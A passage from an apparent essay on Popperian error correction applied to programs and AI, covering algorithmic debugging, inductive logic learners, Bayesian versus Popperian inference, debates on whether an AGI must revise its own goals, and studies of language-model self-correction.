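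- The specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do, leaves the case open. This may be harmless, or it may be a gap in her idea of what counts as correct.
- The program and the specification are both wrong, because the doctors never wanted 12-year-olds to have the adult dose.

She can't tell from the surviving mutant alone which of these is true. But the proportion of mutants that her tests catch is a rough estimate of the first of the three measures, how soon an error would show.

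This figure is a better guide to some errors than to others. *Persistent Software Errors*, an analysis of problem reports from large software projects, found that most of the errors that escaped early detection were errors of omitted logic, where the code was less complex than the problem required. The dosing program, for example, might not account for kidney disease, which can require a lower dose. Mutants alter existing code, so the tests could catch every mutant and still miss this omission, which also leaves no faulty line to locate.

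### The danger of the word "verified"

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised the hope that programmers would soon use machines to prove that their programs meet their specifications. They imagined a programmer who feeds a program and its specification into an automatic verifier and comes back some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program is formally correct, but still doesn't know within what limits it will work or what will happen when it goes beyond them.

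They worried more about how believing this message changes people's behavior. Designers who feel sure that a structure is right tend to remove the safeguards they built in when they were less sure. When a failure does come, it is then massive and uncontrolled, a pattern known as the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors, on the grounds that verified programs should not have any.

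De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also predicted that no verifier would ever pass a large real program. That was too pessimistic, because programmers have since verified a C compiler and the core of an operating system. The warning about safeguards does not depend on that prediction. Someone could prove that the dosing program always prints five times the number in the weight box, and the patient would still get 750 milligrams. The proof would help the person investigating the accident, because she could stop suspecting the arithmetic and look at what the number meant. It would do harm only if the hospital had stopped comparing weights with earlier visits because of it.

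### Counting the questions

For some programs, how precisely someone can locate an error can be measured by counting. Ehud Shapiro's *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (1981) based a learning algorithm on Popper's conjectures and refutations. When the algorithm's rules together led to a false conclusion, it used a procedure called contradiction backtracing to decide which rule to blame. Shapiro turned this idea into a general method for finding errors in programs in *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983), which began as his doctoral thesis at Yale.

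Shapiro worked in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules and a computer runs it by deducing conclusions from them. Suppose that a clinic uses a program of this kind to trace inherited diseases, so that only biological parents count. It has three rules:

- Rule 1: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.
- Rule 2: X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y.
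- Rule 3: X is a parent of Y if X is married to the mother of Y.

It also has three facts, that Alice is the mother of Ben, that Ben is the father of Carla, and that David is married to Alice. From these it deduces that David is Carla's grandparent. A doctor knows that this is false, because David is Ben's stepfather. The deduction used all six statements, so at least one of them must be false. Contradiction backtracing starts from the false conclusion and works backwards, with the doctor as the judge of each statement on the way:

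1. By rule 1, the conclusion came from "David is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Carla". Is David a parent of Ben? The doctor answers no, so the error lies in how the program arrived at that statement.
2. By rule 3, that statement came from "David is married to Alice" and "Alice is the mother of Ben". Is David married to Alice? Yes.
3. Is Alice the mother of Ben? Yes.

Both conditions of rule 3 are true here and its conclusion is false, so rule 3 is false. The doctor found this out from three answers, without reading any rules. She avoided the Duhem–Quine problem, the difficulty of knowing which of several assumptions to blame, because she already knew whether each intermediate statement was true. The owner of the dark lamp did not know whether each of her assumptions was true, so she had to test them one at a time.

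The order of the questions makes little difference with so few statements, but it matters a great deal in longer calculations. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, by Caballero, Riesco and Silva, describes a simple strategy of Shapiro's called single stepping, in which the judge checks each result after the results it depends on. Shapiro also proposed a faster strategy, divide-and-query, in which the judge starts with a result that splits the suspect part of the calculation as nearly as possible in half. If that result is wrong, the error is in the part that produced it, and if it is right, she can ignore that part.

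Suppose a pharmacy's program calculates the stock of a drug from 1,000 entries, updating the figure after each one. It mishandles entry 700, so the final figure is wrong. A pharmacist who single-steps from the beginning has to check 700 figures. If she traces back from the end, she checks 301. With divide-and-query, she first checks the figure after entry 500, which is right, then the one after entry 750, which is wrong. She keeps halving the remaining range and finds the faulty step after ten checks.

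| Steps in the chain | Single stepping, at most | Divide-and-query, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 checks | 4 checks |
| 1,000 | 999 checks | 10 checks |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 checks | 20 checks |

For a chain of *n* steps, single stepping can take *n* − 1 checks, while divide-and-query takes about log₂ *n*, the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching 1.

These savings depend on how the programmer built the program. If it adds 1,000 independent figures directly, the pharmacist has no halfway point to check and may have to check all 1,000, because confirming one figure doesn't rule out errors in the others. If it instead adds the figures in groups of ten, then adds those subtotals in groups of ten, and then adds the ten results, the pharmacist checks at most ten results at each of three levels, or 30 in all. Both programs print the same total when nothing is wrong, but an error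 in the second is far easier to find.

How easily an error can be found depends on how many questions the user must answer, how hard they are, and how much memory the debugger needs. Maclarty, who worked on a debugger for the language Mercury, notes that divide-and-query is optimal in the worst case for the number of questions, but that earlier versions often needed more memory than was available. A question can also be hard to answer, such as when the result is a list of hundreds of items. Maclarty's debugger lets the user mark the wrong part of the result, then jumps to the code that computed it.

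All these methods need a judge who knows the right answers, and they help her find an error but not repair it. If the clinic deleted rule 3, the program would no longer classify David as a grandparent, but it might also lose true conclusions about married fathers whom nobody had entered as fathers.

Often nobody can say whether an intermediate result is right, so a programmer has to guess. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* describes a cycle of hypothesis, prediction and experiment that ends in a diagnosis, which is a theory that explains the failure and predicts that a certain fix will remove it. His example is a sorting program that receives 11 and 14 and prints 0 and 11. One guess is that the program sorts three numbers instead of two and has picked up a stray zero from memory. A programmer can test this by displaying how many numbers the program sorts.

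### Faults in neural networks

A neural network computes its answers with a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Errors in its output need not be harder to detect than those of other programs. If a language model recommends 750 milligrams, a pharmacist can object just as she would to the dosing program. The error is harder to locate and repair. Shapiro's judge could say whether David was Ben's parent, but a single weight is neither true nor false by itself, so nobody can judge whether it is correct.

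Training also assigns responsibility for errors, but spreads it across the weights. After a wrong answer, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. A training step can change thousands of weights that also contribute to correct answers, whereas backtracing traced an error to one rule and left the others alone.

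Correcting one error in a neural network can introduce another, as a network with just two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, shows. Its answer to question A is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which should be 4, and its answer to question B is *w*₁, which should be 2. The weights start at 2 and 1, so B is right but A comes out as 3. Training on A alone raises both weights equally, to 2.5 and 1.5, which makes A right but B wrong. Training on both questions together would find weights of 2 and 2, which answer both correctly. Training on A alone spoils B because both answers depend on *w*₁. If the questions shared no weights, training on A could not affect B.

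When a large network loses old abilities during new training, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Thomas attributes it to a fault in how networks represent what they have learnt, which Kumar and colleagues described in 2025. They call a representation fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be separate affect one another. Correcting one piece of a fractured idea leaves the others unchanged, so the repair is incomplete. When pieces are entangled, correcting one can damage another, as with questions A and B. Engineers can limit the damage, for example by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, or giving each task some weights of its own.

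Kumar and colleagues compared networks trained in the usual way with networks evolved through an open-ended search. Their main result was that two networks could produce the same outputs from markedly different internal structures. This matters for the Popperian standard because one network might be much easier to repair than the other, even though no test of those outputs could tell them apart. The networks were small and each produced a single picture, so Thomas's explanation of forgetting is still a conjecture when applied to large models. The comparison also does not measure how hard it is to find a particular error in a network.

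People can find errors in their own ideas even though their brains are no easier to take apart than a language model. According to Popper, they do this by putting the ideas into words and criticising the words. A language model can also write out its intermediate results, and a judge can then check them one at a time, or repeatedly halve the stretch that could contain the error. Errors in the model's written argument are then as easy to locate as they would be in a person's. But the check reveals the source of the model's mistake only if its answer depended on the written steps. If the model reached its answer in some other way, every step could be right and the answer wrong, and correcting a step might change nothing.

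### A weak program that is easy to correct

A critic can object that this standard favours less capable programs. A language model is much harder to check and repair than a pocket calculator, but it can do far more. Wolfram argues in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that a program's computational effectiveness fundamentally trades off against how prone it is to bugs. If so, always choosing the program that is easiest to correct would mean giving up a great deal of capability.

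Popper compared systems of government by how they deal with bad rulers, not by how good their present rulers are. His standard suggests judging a program by how it is likely to improve rather than by how well it works today. Suppose that an open program gives wrong answers in 10% of cases in its first month, and that people find and repair a fifth of its remaining errors every month. An opaque rival is wrong in only 5% of cases, but nobody can repair it. The open program becomes more accurate than its rival in the fifth month. If people use both equally, it has also made fewer mistakes in total by the end of the ninth month.

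The opaque program would be the better choice if the numbers were different. Its developers may be able to replace it with a better one every few months without finding out what was wrong with the old one. Language models have improved roughly this way, and voters do much the same when they dismiss a government without agreeing on which of its policies failed. Replacement works well if errors show quickly and do little harm, as when a chess program loses a game. It is riskier for a dosing program, because a hidden error could injure many patients before anyone noticed it, and the next version might contain the same error.

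Popper valued theories with a lot of content, so he would not have preferred the calculator. A program that attempts almost nothing is easy to correct for that reason alone, and it leaves the original problem unsolved. The standard is therefore most useful for choosing between programs that attempt the same task, or for deciding how to build one.

The calculation also leaves out errors that a program's design makes impossible to repair. The open program could not keep losing a fifth of its errors every month if some of them were of this kind. For example, people can correct the figure of 5 milligrams per kilogram as often as they like, but a formula that uses only the patient's weight will never account for how well her kidneys work.

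## Learning from refuted guesses and changing the set of possible guesses

A learning system's hypothesis space is the set of all guesses it can express. If a program can adjust only the number by which a dosing formula multiplies body weight, the right formula for a patient with kidney disease lies outside its space. A learner can therefore be excellent at discarding wrong guesses and still never find the right one.

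### A logic learner named Popper

Cropper and Morel's *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) describes a program that learns logical rules from examples. They named it Popper, after the philosopher, and treat each failed guess as a refutation. The program generates a guess, made up of one or more rules, and tests it on the examples. If the guess fails, the program works out which other guesses must fail for the same reason and excludes them without testing them.

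One of their examples is learning to find the last element of a list. People supply two positive examples, which the rules must reproduce: the last letter of "laura" is a, and the last letter of "penelope" is e. They also supply two negative examples, which the rules must not reproduce: that the last letter of "emma" is m, and that the last letter of "james" is e. Suppose that the program can express only eight guesses. It then proceeds like this:

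1. It guesses that the last element is the first element. This gives l for "laura" and p for "penelope", so the guess misses both positive examples. Extra conditions could only make it cover fewer cases, so the program also discards the two guesses that add conditions to it.
2. It guesses that the last element is the second element. This happens to be right for "laura" and "penelope", but it gives m for "emma", which is a negative example. An additional rule could only add more answers, so the program also discards the two guesses that add a rule to this one. One of them adds the correct rule, but it would still give m for "emma".
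3. It guesses that the last element is the first element of the reversed list. This agrees with all four examples, and the program stops.

Two refutations removed six of the eight guesses. In general, a guess that misses a positive example rules out its specialisations, which add conditions to it. A guess that covers a negative example rules out its generalisations, which cover at least the same examples. Cropper and Morel proved that neither step discards a correct answer.

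They also measured how much this helps by comparing the program with a version that discards only the guess that failed. Both had five minutes for each of ten tasks on lists, with ten positive and ten negative examples per task. The full program reached at least 98% accuracy on all ten, while the reduced version failed on six. Both learned to check whether every number in a list is even, the full program in 4 seconds and the reduced version in 159.

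### What people still supply

People choose the learner's examples, its vocabulary and the maximum size of its guesses. These choices fix the hypothesis space before learning starts. Suppose that a rule may define one relation and may use *d* others as conditions, that each relation takes two arguments, and that a rule may contain three variables and at most two conditions. By Cropper and Morel's formula, the number of possible rules is at most

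*R* = 9 × [9*d* + 9*d*(9*d* − 1)/2]

and the number of programs with one or two rules is at most *R* + *R*(*R* − 1)/2. If the vocabulary contains only "first element" and "rest of the list", *d* is 2 and there are about 1.2 million programs. Adding "reversed list" raises this to about 5.8 million. Each extra word makes the search longer, but a missing word can make it hopeless. Without "reversed list", no program of this kind can find the last element of lists of every length unless its rules may refer to themselves.

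The learner also treats all the information people give it as correct. The 2020 version could not handle mislabelled examples, so one wrong label could make it permanently reject the correct rule. The learner deals with the Duhem–Quine problem, the difficulty of knowing which of several assumptions is wrong, by always rejecting the guess.

Later versions changed some of this. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes a stage that combines promising partial programs into a complete one. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extension called POPPI, which adds predicate invention, the ability to add new words to the vocabulary. A learner that knows only "mother" and "father" needs four rules to define "grandparent", one for each combination. If it first invents "parent", it needs two short rules for that and one for "grandparent", and "great-grandparent"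 then takes one more rule instead of eight. The new word can bring a definition within the limits on size, although the old words could express the same things.

*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses the learner to help check language models. The learner works out from examples how pairs of relations combine, and a checker then compares the steps of a model's reasoning with the resulting table. (An AI agent called POPPER, which tests hypotheses, is a different system.)

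### Looking for contradictions between ideas

A person usually has no list of right and wrong answers to learn from. *CTP Theory* (2019), an online post by a follower of Popper and Deutsch, sketches a mind that would find its errors by looking for contradictions between its own ideas. The letters stand for claim, theory and problem. A claim is a statement of fact, a theory is a function that produces new claims from old ones, and a problem is a contradiction between claims. The post's example has two claims and two theories:

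- Claim A: my cat is calico.
- Claim B: my cat is male.
- Theory C: all calico cats are female.
- Theory D: if something is female, it isn't male.

A and C together imply that the cat is female. With D, this implies that the cat is not male, which contradicts B, although no two of the four ideas contradict each other directly. The mind records how it derived each claim, so it can trace the contradiction back to all four ideas, much as Shapiro's backtracing does. Shapiro's procedure could query a judge about each step, but this mind has no judge, so it varies the theories blindly until the contradiction no longer follows.

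The sketch allows the mind to change C or D but not A or B, although the owner may be wrong about the cat's sex. In this case changing a theory happens to be right, because a few calico cats are male. But the mind could remove the contradiction much more easily by replacing C with a theory that never concludes anything, which would also destroy whatever was useful in C. The post's author has no rule for rejecting such repairs and calls this the most important open problem in the proposal.

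Popper objected when people made changes of this kind to save a scientific theory. The logic learner avoids the trap because people have given it positive examples, which a rule that concludes nothing would fail to cover. So the sketch lacks something close to those examples.

The sketch avoids the learner's limited vocabulary because its theories are programs in a language that can express any computable function, and its method of variation must be able to produce any such program. But it doesn't specify which theories the mind should try first, or when to add a new theory instead of altering an old one.

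### Errors that a system cannot reach

In two October 2025 papers, Thomas centred his account of general intelligence on the limits of the hypothesis space. He defines an AGI as a non-biological system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". He distinguishes intelligence, which is how efficiently a system creates such knowledge, from competence, which is its ability to use it. By these definitions, a language model can be highly competent but have little intelligence, even if it has acquired a vast number of explanations in training.

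An error is reachable, in his terms, if the system can express a guess that would correct it. He asks three questions about any proposed general intelligence:

- How do its errors change as it acts and learns, including hidden errors that have not yet caused a visible failure?
- Which errors are unreachable with the hypotheses it now has?
- How does it produce new hypotheses that bring those errors within reach, and how does it test them?

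More data cannot make up for a hypothesis that the system cannot express. Suppose a program studies records from a house where a thermostat keeps the room at exactly 20 degrees. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heating adds 15 degrees, and when it is 12 degrees outside, it adds 8. In the records, the room is at 20 degrees whatever the heating does. If the program's hypotheses describe only which readings occur together, it may conclude that the owner could switch off the heating to save money without making the room colder. Another ten years of the same records would not expose the mistake. To correct it, the program needs hypotheses about what would happen if someone interfered with the heating.

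Thomas also wants a system to store its explanations in parts that it can correct separately. He calls this the locality–autonomy principle. In the house, the weather does not depend on the heating. Turning the heating up should therefore leave the model's prediction of the weather unchanged (locality), and so should a revised account of how the boiler works (autonomy). In the simplest case, for any mechanism *M* that does not depend on the heating,

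∂*M*/∂*x* = 0 and ∂*M*/∂θ = 0

where *x* is the state of the heating and θ stands for the numbers that describe how the heating works. A network that answers two questions with a shared weight can violate the second condition, because correcting one answer changes the other.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, proposes building such models out of constraints. Let *o* be the temperature outside, *h* the number of degrees that the heating adds and *r* the temperature of the room. On a day when it is 5 degrees outside, the model looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

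(*o* − 5)² + (*h* − (20 − *o*))² + (*r* − (*o* + *h*))²

The first term describes the weather, the middle one the thermostat and the last one the effect of the heating. The smallest possible sum is zero, with *o* = 5, *h* = 15 and *r* = 20. If someone overrides the thermostat and sets the heating to add 10 degrees, the middle term is deleted and *h* is set to 10. The room is then at 15 degrees and the weather is unchanged. But if someone who does not know the weather reads on the boiler that it is adding 10 degrees, she should conclude that it is 10 degrees outside and 20 in the room. The model can therefore be used to calculate both the effect of setting a value and what follows from observing it.

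The house model is easy to correct because someone has already chosen the right variables. Deleting or altering a term would not lead the program to consider an open window as well. Thomas accepts that the second paper does not directly address AGI, and he leaves experiments to future work. The principles only partly answer his question about finding new hypotheses, because they make an explanation easier to change but do not produce a better one.

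### Does training keep a language model in a fixed space?

Thomas argues that the hypothesis space of a language model is closed. The model's architecture, its vocabulary and the length of text it can take in determine a set of possible models, one for each setting of the weights. Training selects one of these models and never adds new ones. Letting the model reason for longer changes only how it samples its answers. On his account, the space grows only when engineers change the system, for example by adding image input or an external memory.

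This is mathematically correct, but it does not determine which explanations the model can express. A person's brain also has a limited number of cells and can only be in the states those cells allow, yet people have new ideas. Deutsch argues that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other, so people can think whatever an AGI can, given enough time and memory. The same reasoning suggests that a fixed set of weight settings need not mean a fixed set of theories. A language model can write down a theory of the house that includes open windows, even though its weights stay within the same set.

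Two of Thomas's other points are harder to answer. The first is that a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so a criticism made in one conversation does not change what the model does in the next unless something else stores it. The second is that people supply much of these models' apparent creativity by asking probing questions, noticing bad answers, and publishing good ones. The published conversations can therefore become more impressive even though the model has not changed. The second point is plausible for conversations, but it explains less about an agent that works for hours without a person choosing among its attempts.

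### Popper and Miller against the Bayesians

Bayesians give each hypothesis a probability and revise that probability as evidence comes in. Evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis if the hypothesis makes that evidence more likely. Deutsch objects that this procedure can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but cannot produce a new one. In 1983 Popper and the philosopher David Miller made the stronger objection that even when evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, it gives no support to the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

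A lottery with ten tickets, numbered 1 to 10, and one winner illustrates the argument. Each ticket has the same chance of winning. H is the hypothesis that ticket 1 won, and E is the statement that the winning number is 5 or lower. H implies E, and learning E raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.2. Popper and Miller split H into two statements, "H or E" and "H or not E". H is true exactly when both are true.

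| Statement | Tickets that would make it true | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| H or E | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| H or not E | 1 and 6 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The rise of 0.1 in the probability of H is the sum of a rise of 0.5 and a fall of 0.4. The rise belongs to "H or E", which the evidence proves outright. Popper and Miller regarded "H or not E" as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, because it and E have no consequences in common except logical truths. Its probability always changes by

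−P(not E) × (1 − P(H given E))

which here is −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. This number can never be positive. They concluded that what looks like inductive support is only deduction.

The arithmetic is right, but the natural objection is that "H or not E" is not what H adds to the evidence. In the lottery, this statement became less likely because the news ruled out tickets 6 to 10, which a person who believes in ticket 1 never thought would win. Beyond the news, she believes that the winner was ticket 1 and not 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the news does not count against that.

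The result also depends on how one divides the hypothesis. Thomas presents the argument with a different formula, which splits H into the cases where E is true and the cases where E is false. In the lottery example, neither part then loses support. Support for the first part rises by 0.1, and support for the second does not change because H cannot be true if E is false.

A Bayesian can also point to predictions. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. Before the first toss, the probability that the second toss will be heads is 3/4. If the first toss is heads, this probability rises to 5/6, although the first result does not logically imply anything about the second. Popper and Miller can split this prediction in the same way, and the probability of "the second toss is heads or the first is tails" falls from 7/8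 to 5/6. But a gambler deciding how to bet on the second toss still needs the 5/6, whatever the increase is called.

Thomas mentions two standard replies. The first is that many Bayesians want only to compare hypotheses. For example, ten heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one by 1,024 to 1, because each head is twice as likely with the two-headed coin. Thomas accepts such comparisons. The second reply concerns the claim that universal laws have a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. Whether a law's probability is zero depends on how one represents the possibilities and distributes the initial probabilities, and a Bayesian can give a law a probability above zero.

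Thomas answers that updating on observations still cannot reveal what an intervention would do. The thermostat example shows that he is right about updating on records alone. But a Bayesian can consider both the hypothesis that heating warms the room and the hypothesis that it doesn't, and then override the thermostat. If the room cools to 15 degrees, she knows which hypothesis to reject. Updating probabilities would not give her the hypothesis about heating if she had not thought of it. Popper's theory wouldn't either, since he left the origin of ideas to psychology.

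A program can also use both Popperian and Bayesian methods. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, then chose and carried out experiments that would distinguish between them. Looking for experiments that could count against a hypothesis is Popperian, but Adam also used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis, which is Bayesian. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way.

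### A space that leaves nothing out

One reply to the charge of a closed hypothesis space is to start with a space that already holds every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning, proposed this in the 1960s. In his scheme, the hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run, and each is a guess about the whole stream of data. A program that is *n* bits long has a weight of

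2^(−*n*)

so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. When new data arrive, the scheme crosses out every program whose output disagrees with them. It predicts the next piece of data by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possibility. If the data really come from a computable process, the predictions get closer and closer to the best possible ones.

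This scheme learns by refutation, since a surviving program gains weight only relative to those that have failed. Popper would object to the weights, because he did not think that simpler theories were more probable. But the scheme can express any computable correction to its errors.

No computer can work out the exact weights this method requires, because some programs never produce another output and no general procedure can identify all of them. A practical version has to limit the programs' length or running time, so it may never try the right program.

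Surviving programs can also fit the same data but differ about its causes. For the thermostat records, a program in which the room is always at 20 degrees is about as short as one in which the heating warms it, and both fit the data perfectly. Once someone overrides the thermostat, the new data refute the first program. Solomonoff's scheme could therefore learn about causes from interventions, but only if the data include them, and it does not choose experiments itself.

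Deutsch also did not think an unlimited range of ideas was enough. He wrote that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, but that this space is far too large to search exhaustively. A system may therefore fail to correct an error either because it cannot express the correction or because it can express it but has no realistic chance of finding it.

### Models that write and run their own programs

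Many language models can now write a program, run it, read the result and write another. Programming languages are universal, so such a system can express any computable hypothesis that fits into its memory. It can add a variable for open windows without waiting for an engineer. By Thomas's criterion, its hypothesis space is larger than that of the model alone, because engineers gave it a new interface. With that interface, it seems to need no further help from them to express other computable hypotheses.

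A language model may still be unable to find the right program, even though it gives every possible next piece of text some probability and so could write any program that fits its context. If the right program is 100 pieces long and the model gives each of the right pieces a probability of one half, it will write that program about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The model's training determines which guesses it will make in practice. Thomas's claim is therefore more convincing if it is about which hypotheses training makes likely, rather than which are possible.

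In a July 2026 experiment, a language model enlarged another learner's set of possible guesses. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Aleph, a logic learner that cannot invent words, learn nine kinds of poker hand, such as a pair or a straight. They disguised the hands as trains, with cars in place of cards, shapes in place of suits and loads in place of ranks. The starting vocabulary had only three words, for the cars in a train and for each car's shape and load. Aleph learned six of the nine concepts when every car had a fixed position, but none without fixed positions, which is closer to how poker works.

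Yu and colleagues then asked seven language models to look at a few examples and invent useful words, which Aleph could use in its rules. Each model tried each concept five times, and an attempt counted as a success only if Aleph found the correct rule. The results depended on how the system checked the new words:

| How the system checked the invented words | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No check | 58% |
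| The language model criticised its own words | 73% |
| A logic program ran the words on examples and returned the results | 80% |

In all three set-ups, the model could also reuse words and rules from earlier tasks. When Yu and colleagues removed this option from the set-up with the logic program, the success rate fell from 80% to 67%.

The language models made possible guesses that Aleph could not make by itself. Nobody had to specify in advance which words it needed, a requirement that had seriously limited earlier logic learners. But the models did not invent concepts that people lacked. Descriptions of matching shapes and consecutive numbers are common in the models' training texts, and anyone who plays poker knows all nine concepts. Yu and colleagues did check the disguise: when they prompted a model to identify the data, it identified them as a train puzzle. When they replaced the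 words for suit and rank with neutral symbols, the model immediately identified the data as poker.

A month later, King still listed as unresolved the problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. He traces the problem back to AM and EURISKO, programs by Douglas Lenat from the 1970s and 1980s that generated their own concepts and rules of thumb. The poker experiment shows that a program can add useful words to its vocabulary, but it was too easy to show whether a program can invent a concept as new as gravity or the gene once was.

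### Must an AGI be able to change its goals?

Deutsch thinks that a system able to express every hypothesis would still not be an AGI if it judged them all by a goal it could not change. In his account, every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining their attention ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. He writes that objectives are "ideas like any others", which a thinker creates and improves along with its other ideas. He concludes that developers who want to make an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

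Thomas includes the same requirement in his definition. A system that only chooses actions to satisfy a given objective has what he calls constrained agency. An AGI also needs autonomous agency, the capacity to use what it has learned to create, change or delete its own objectives.

One obvious reply is that a fixed top-level goal leaves everything below it open to criticism. Suppose a research group's permanent goal is to cure malaria. The group can reject its theory of how the parasite survives treatment, abandon its favourite drug and invent a new kind of measurement. It can also change its standards for a good experiment, because poor standards would delay the cure. Such a group could meet the middle requirement, that a general intelligence detect and correct errors in its own answers and beliefs. It would fail the strong requirement, which also covers standards and goals, only on this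 one goal.

The example of the dark lamp seems at first to support this answer. The owner's test for a successful repair was that the lamp should light, and she could criticise that test because she also wanted a safe house. A defender of fixed goals can say that she judged a narrow goal by a wider one, that all criticism of goals works like this, and that the widest goal never needs to change.

But people also criticise goals by finding conflicts between them, just as the calico cat's owner finds a conflict between her beliefs. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may find that they require different things and revise her idea of either, even if neither is the higher goal. The malaria program has no other goal of equal rank that could conflict with its supreme goal. If the quickest cure would ruin a country's water supply, the program could recognise this as a fact but not as a reason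 to stop. It could not discover that it had been given the wrong goal, which is the kind of error that concerns Deutsch.

It is less clear whether this would also make the program worse at finding explanations. Deutsch argues that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes her worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. His evidence is the near absence of progress during hundreds of thousands of years of prehistory, which he blames on societies that punished every departure from custom. Small populations may also explain the slow progress. Deutsch accepts that population matters but thinks it has never been the largest factor, citing ancient Athens as an example. Even if he is right about prehistory, those societies are poor evidence about a program that may change everything except its goal, because they suppressed new methods and beliefs as well as new goals.

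Human evolution also counts against his conclusion about training. Natural selection always favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced people who choose their own aims, including some who decide to have no children. A fixed external test can therefore produce a mind whose goals are not fixed. Deutsch discusses evolving AGIs in a virtual environment, and his main objection is that it would cause vast suffering, not that it could never work.

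His argument is strongest against goals with a fixed test for success, such as checkmate. Any such test can be wrong, and a mind that could never question it could not correct that error. The argument is weaker against a permanent goal without such a test. A machine whose permanent goal was to understand why things happen would have to keep revising its idea of what counts as understanding, and that goal would not obviously prevent it from finding any particular explanation.

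## How well language models find and fix their own errors

A program with a fixed goal could still meet the middle requirement, which is to detect and correct errors in its own answers and beliefs. Researchers test part of this ability in language models by showing a model its own answer to a question and asking the model to check and revise it. This is called intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information from tools, tests or people. The questions usually have known answers, as in school mathematics, so the experimenters can tell whether the revision was an improvement, but the model has to decide whether to change its answer without being given the correct one.

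These tests are better at measuring whether a model corrects its answers than whether it corrects its beliefs. A model that corrects one sum may still have the fault that caused the error, and the experimenters rarely check whether it makes the same mistake again.

### The arithmetic of a second look

A second look can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is

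*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose that *f* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.03. A model that starts at 60% rises to 66.2%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 89.3%, because it has nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one it could fix. Revision raises accuracy only if

*a* < *f*/(*f* + *b*)

which is about 87% here. At 99% accuracy, a model that fixes a fifth of its errors gains nothing unless it spoils fewer than about one right answer in 500.

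The formula helps to explain a disagreement in the early research. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that methods such as Self-Refine, from 2023, seemed to show that models could improve their work by criticising it. The same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without being told whether they were right. Some of the reported gains had depended on the correct answers. If an experimenter uses these to let a model revise only its wrong answers, *b* is zero by design and accuracy cannot fall. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was.

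Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted fixed and spoiled answers for 29 models whose weights anyone can download. The tests were yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school arithmetic (GSM8K), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal claims. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

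| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Right after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |

Both models fixed the same share of their errors. The larger one spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers, yet revision made it slightly worse and made the smaller one look much better. The smaller model's gain is also suspicious, because its initial accuracy of 17.4% is very low for school arithmetic. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports 40% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on harder competition problems. Zhang's way of asking for the first answer therefore probably lowered the smaller model's initial score, and revision may have done little more than give it another chance to work through the problem.

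The two rates also depend on how the experimenter words the request. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same yes/no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed the models to change their answers increased the number of right answers spoiled more than the number of wrong answers fixed.

A model would do better if it revised only when revision was likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to make that decision from features of the first answer, such as how confident the model was. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8% of the yes/no questions correctly at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. On the causal claims, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier made the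 choice. Zhang calls these results exploratory and could check the records of first and revised answers for only two models. The classifiers also learned from questions with known answers, so a model that uses one has outside help in deciding when to revise.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

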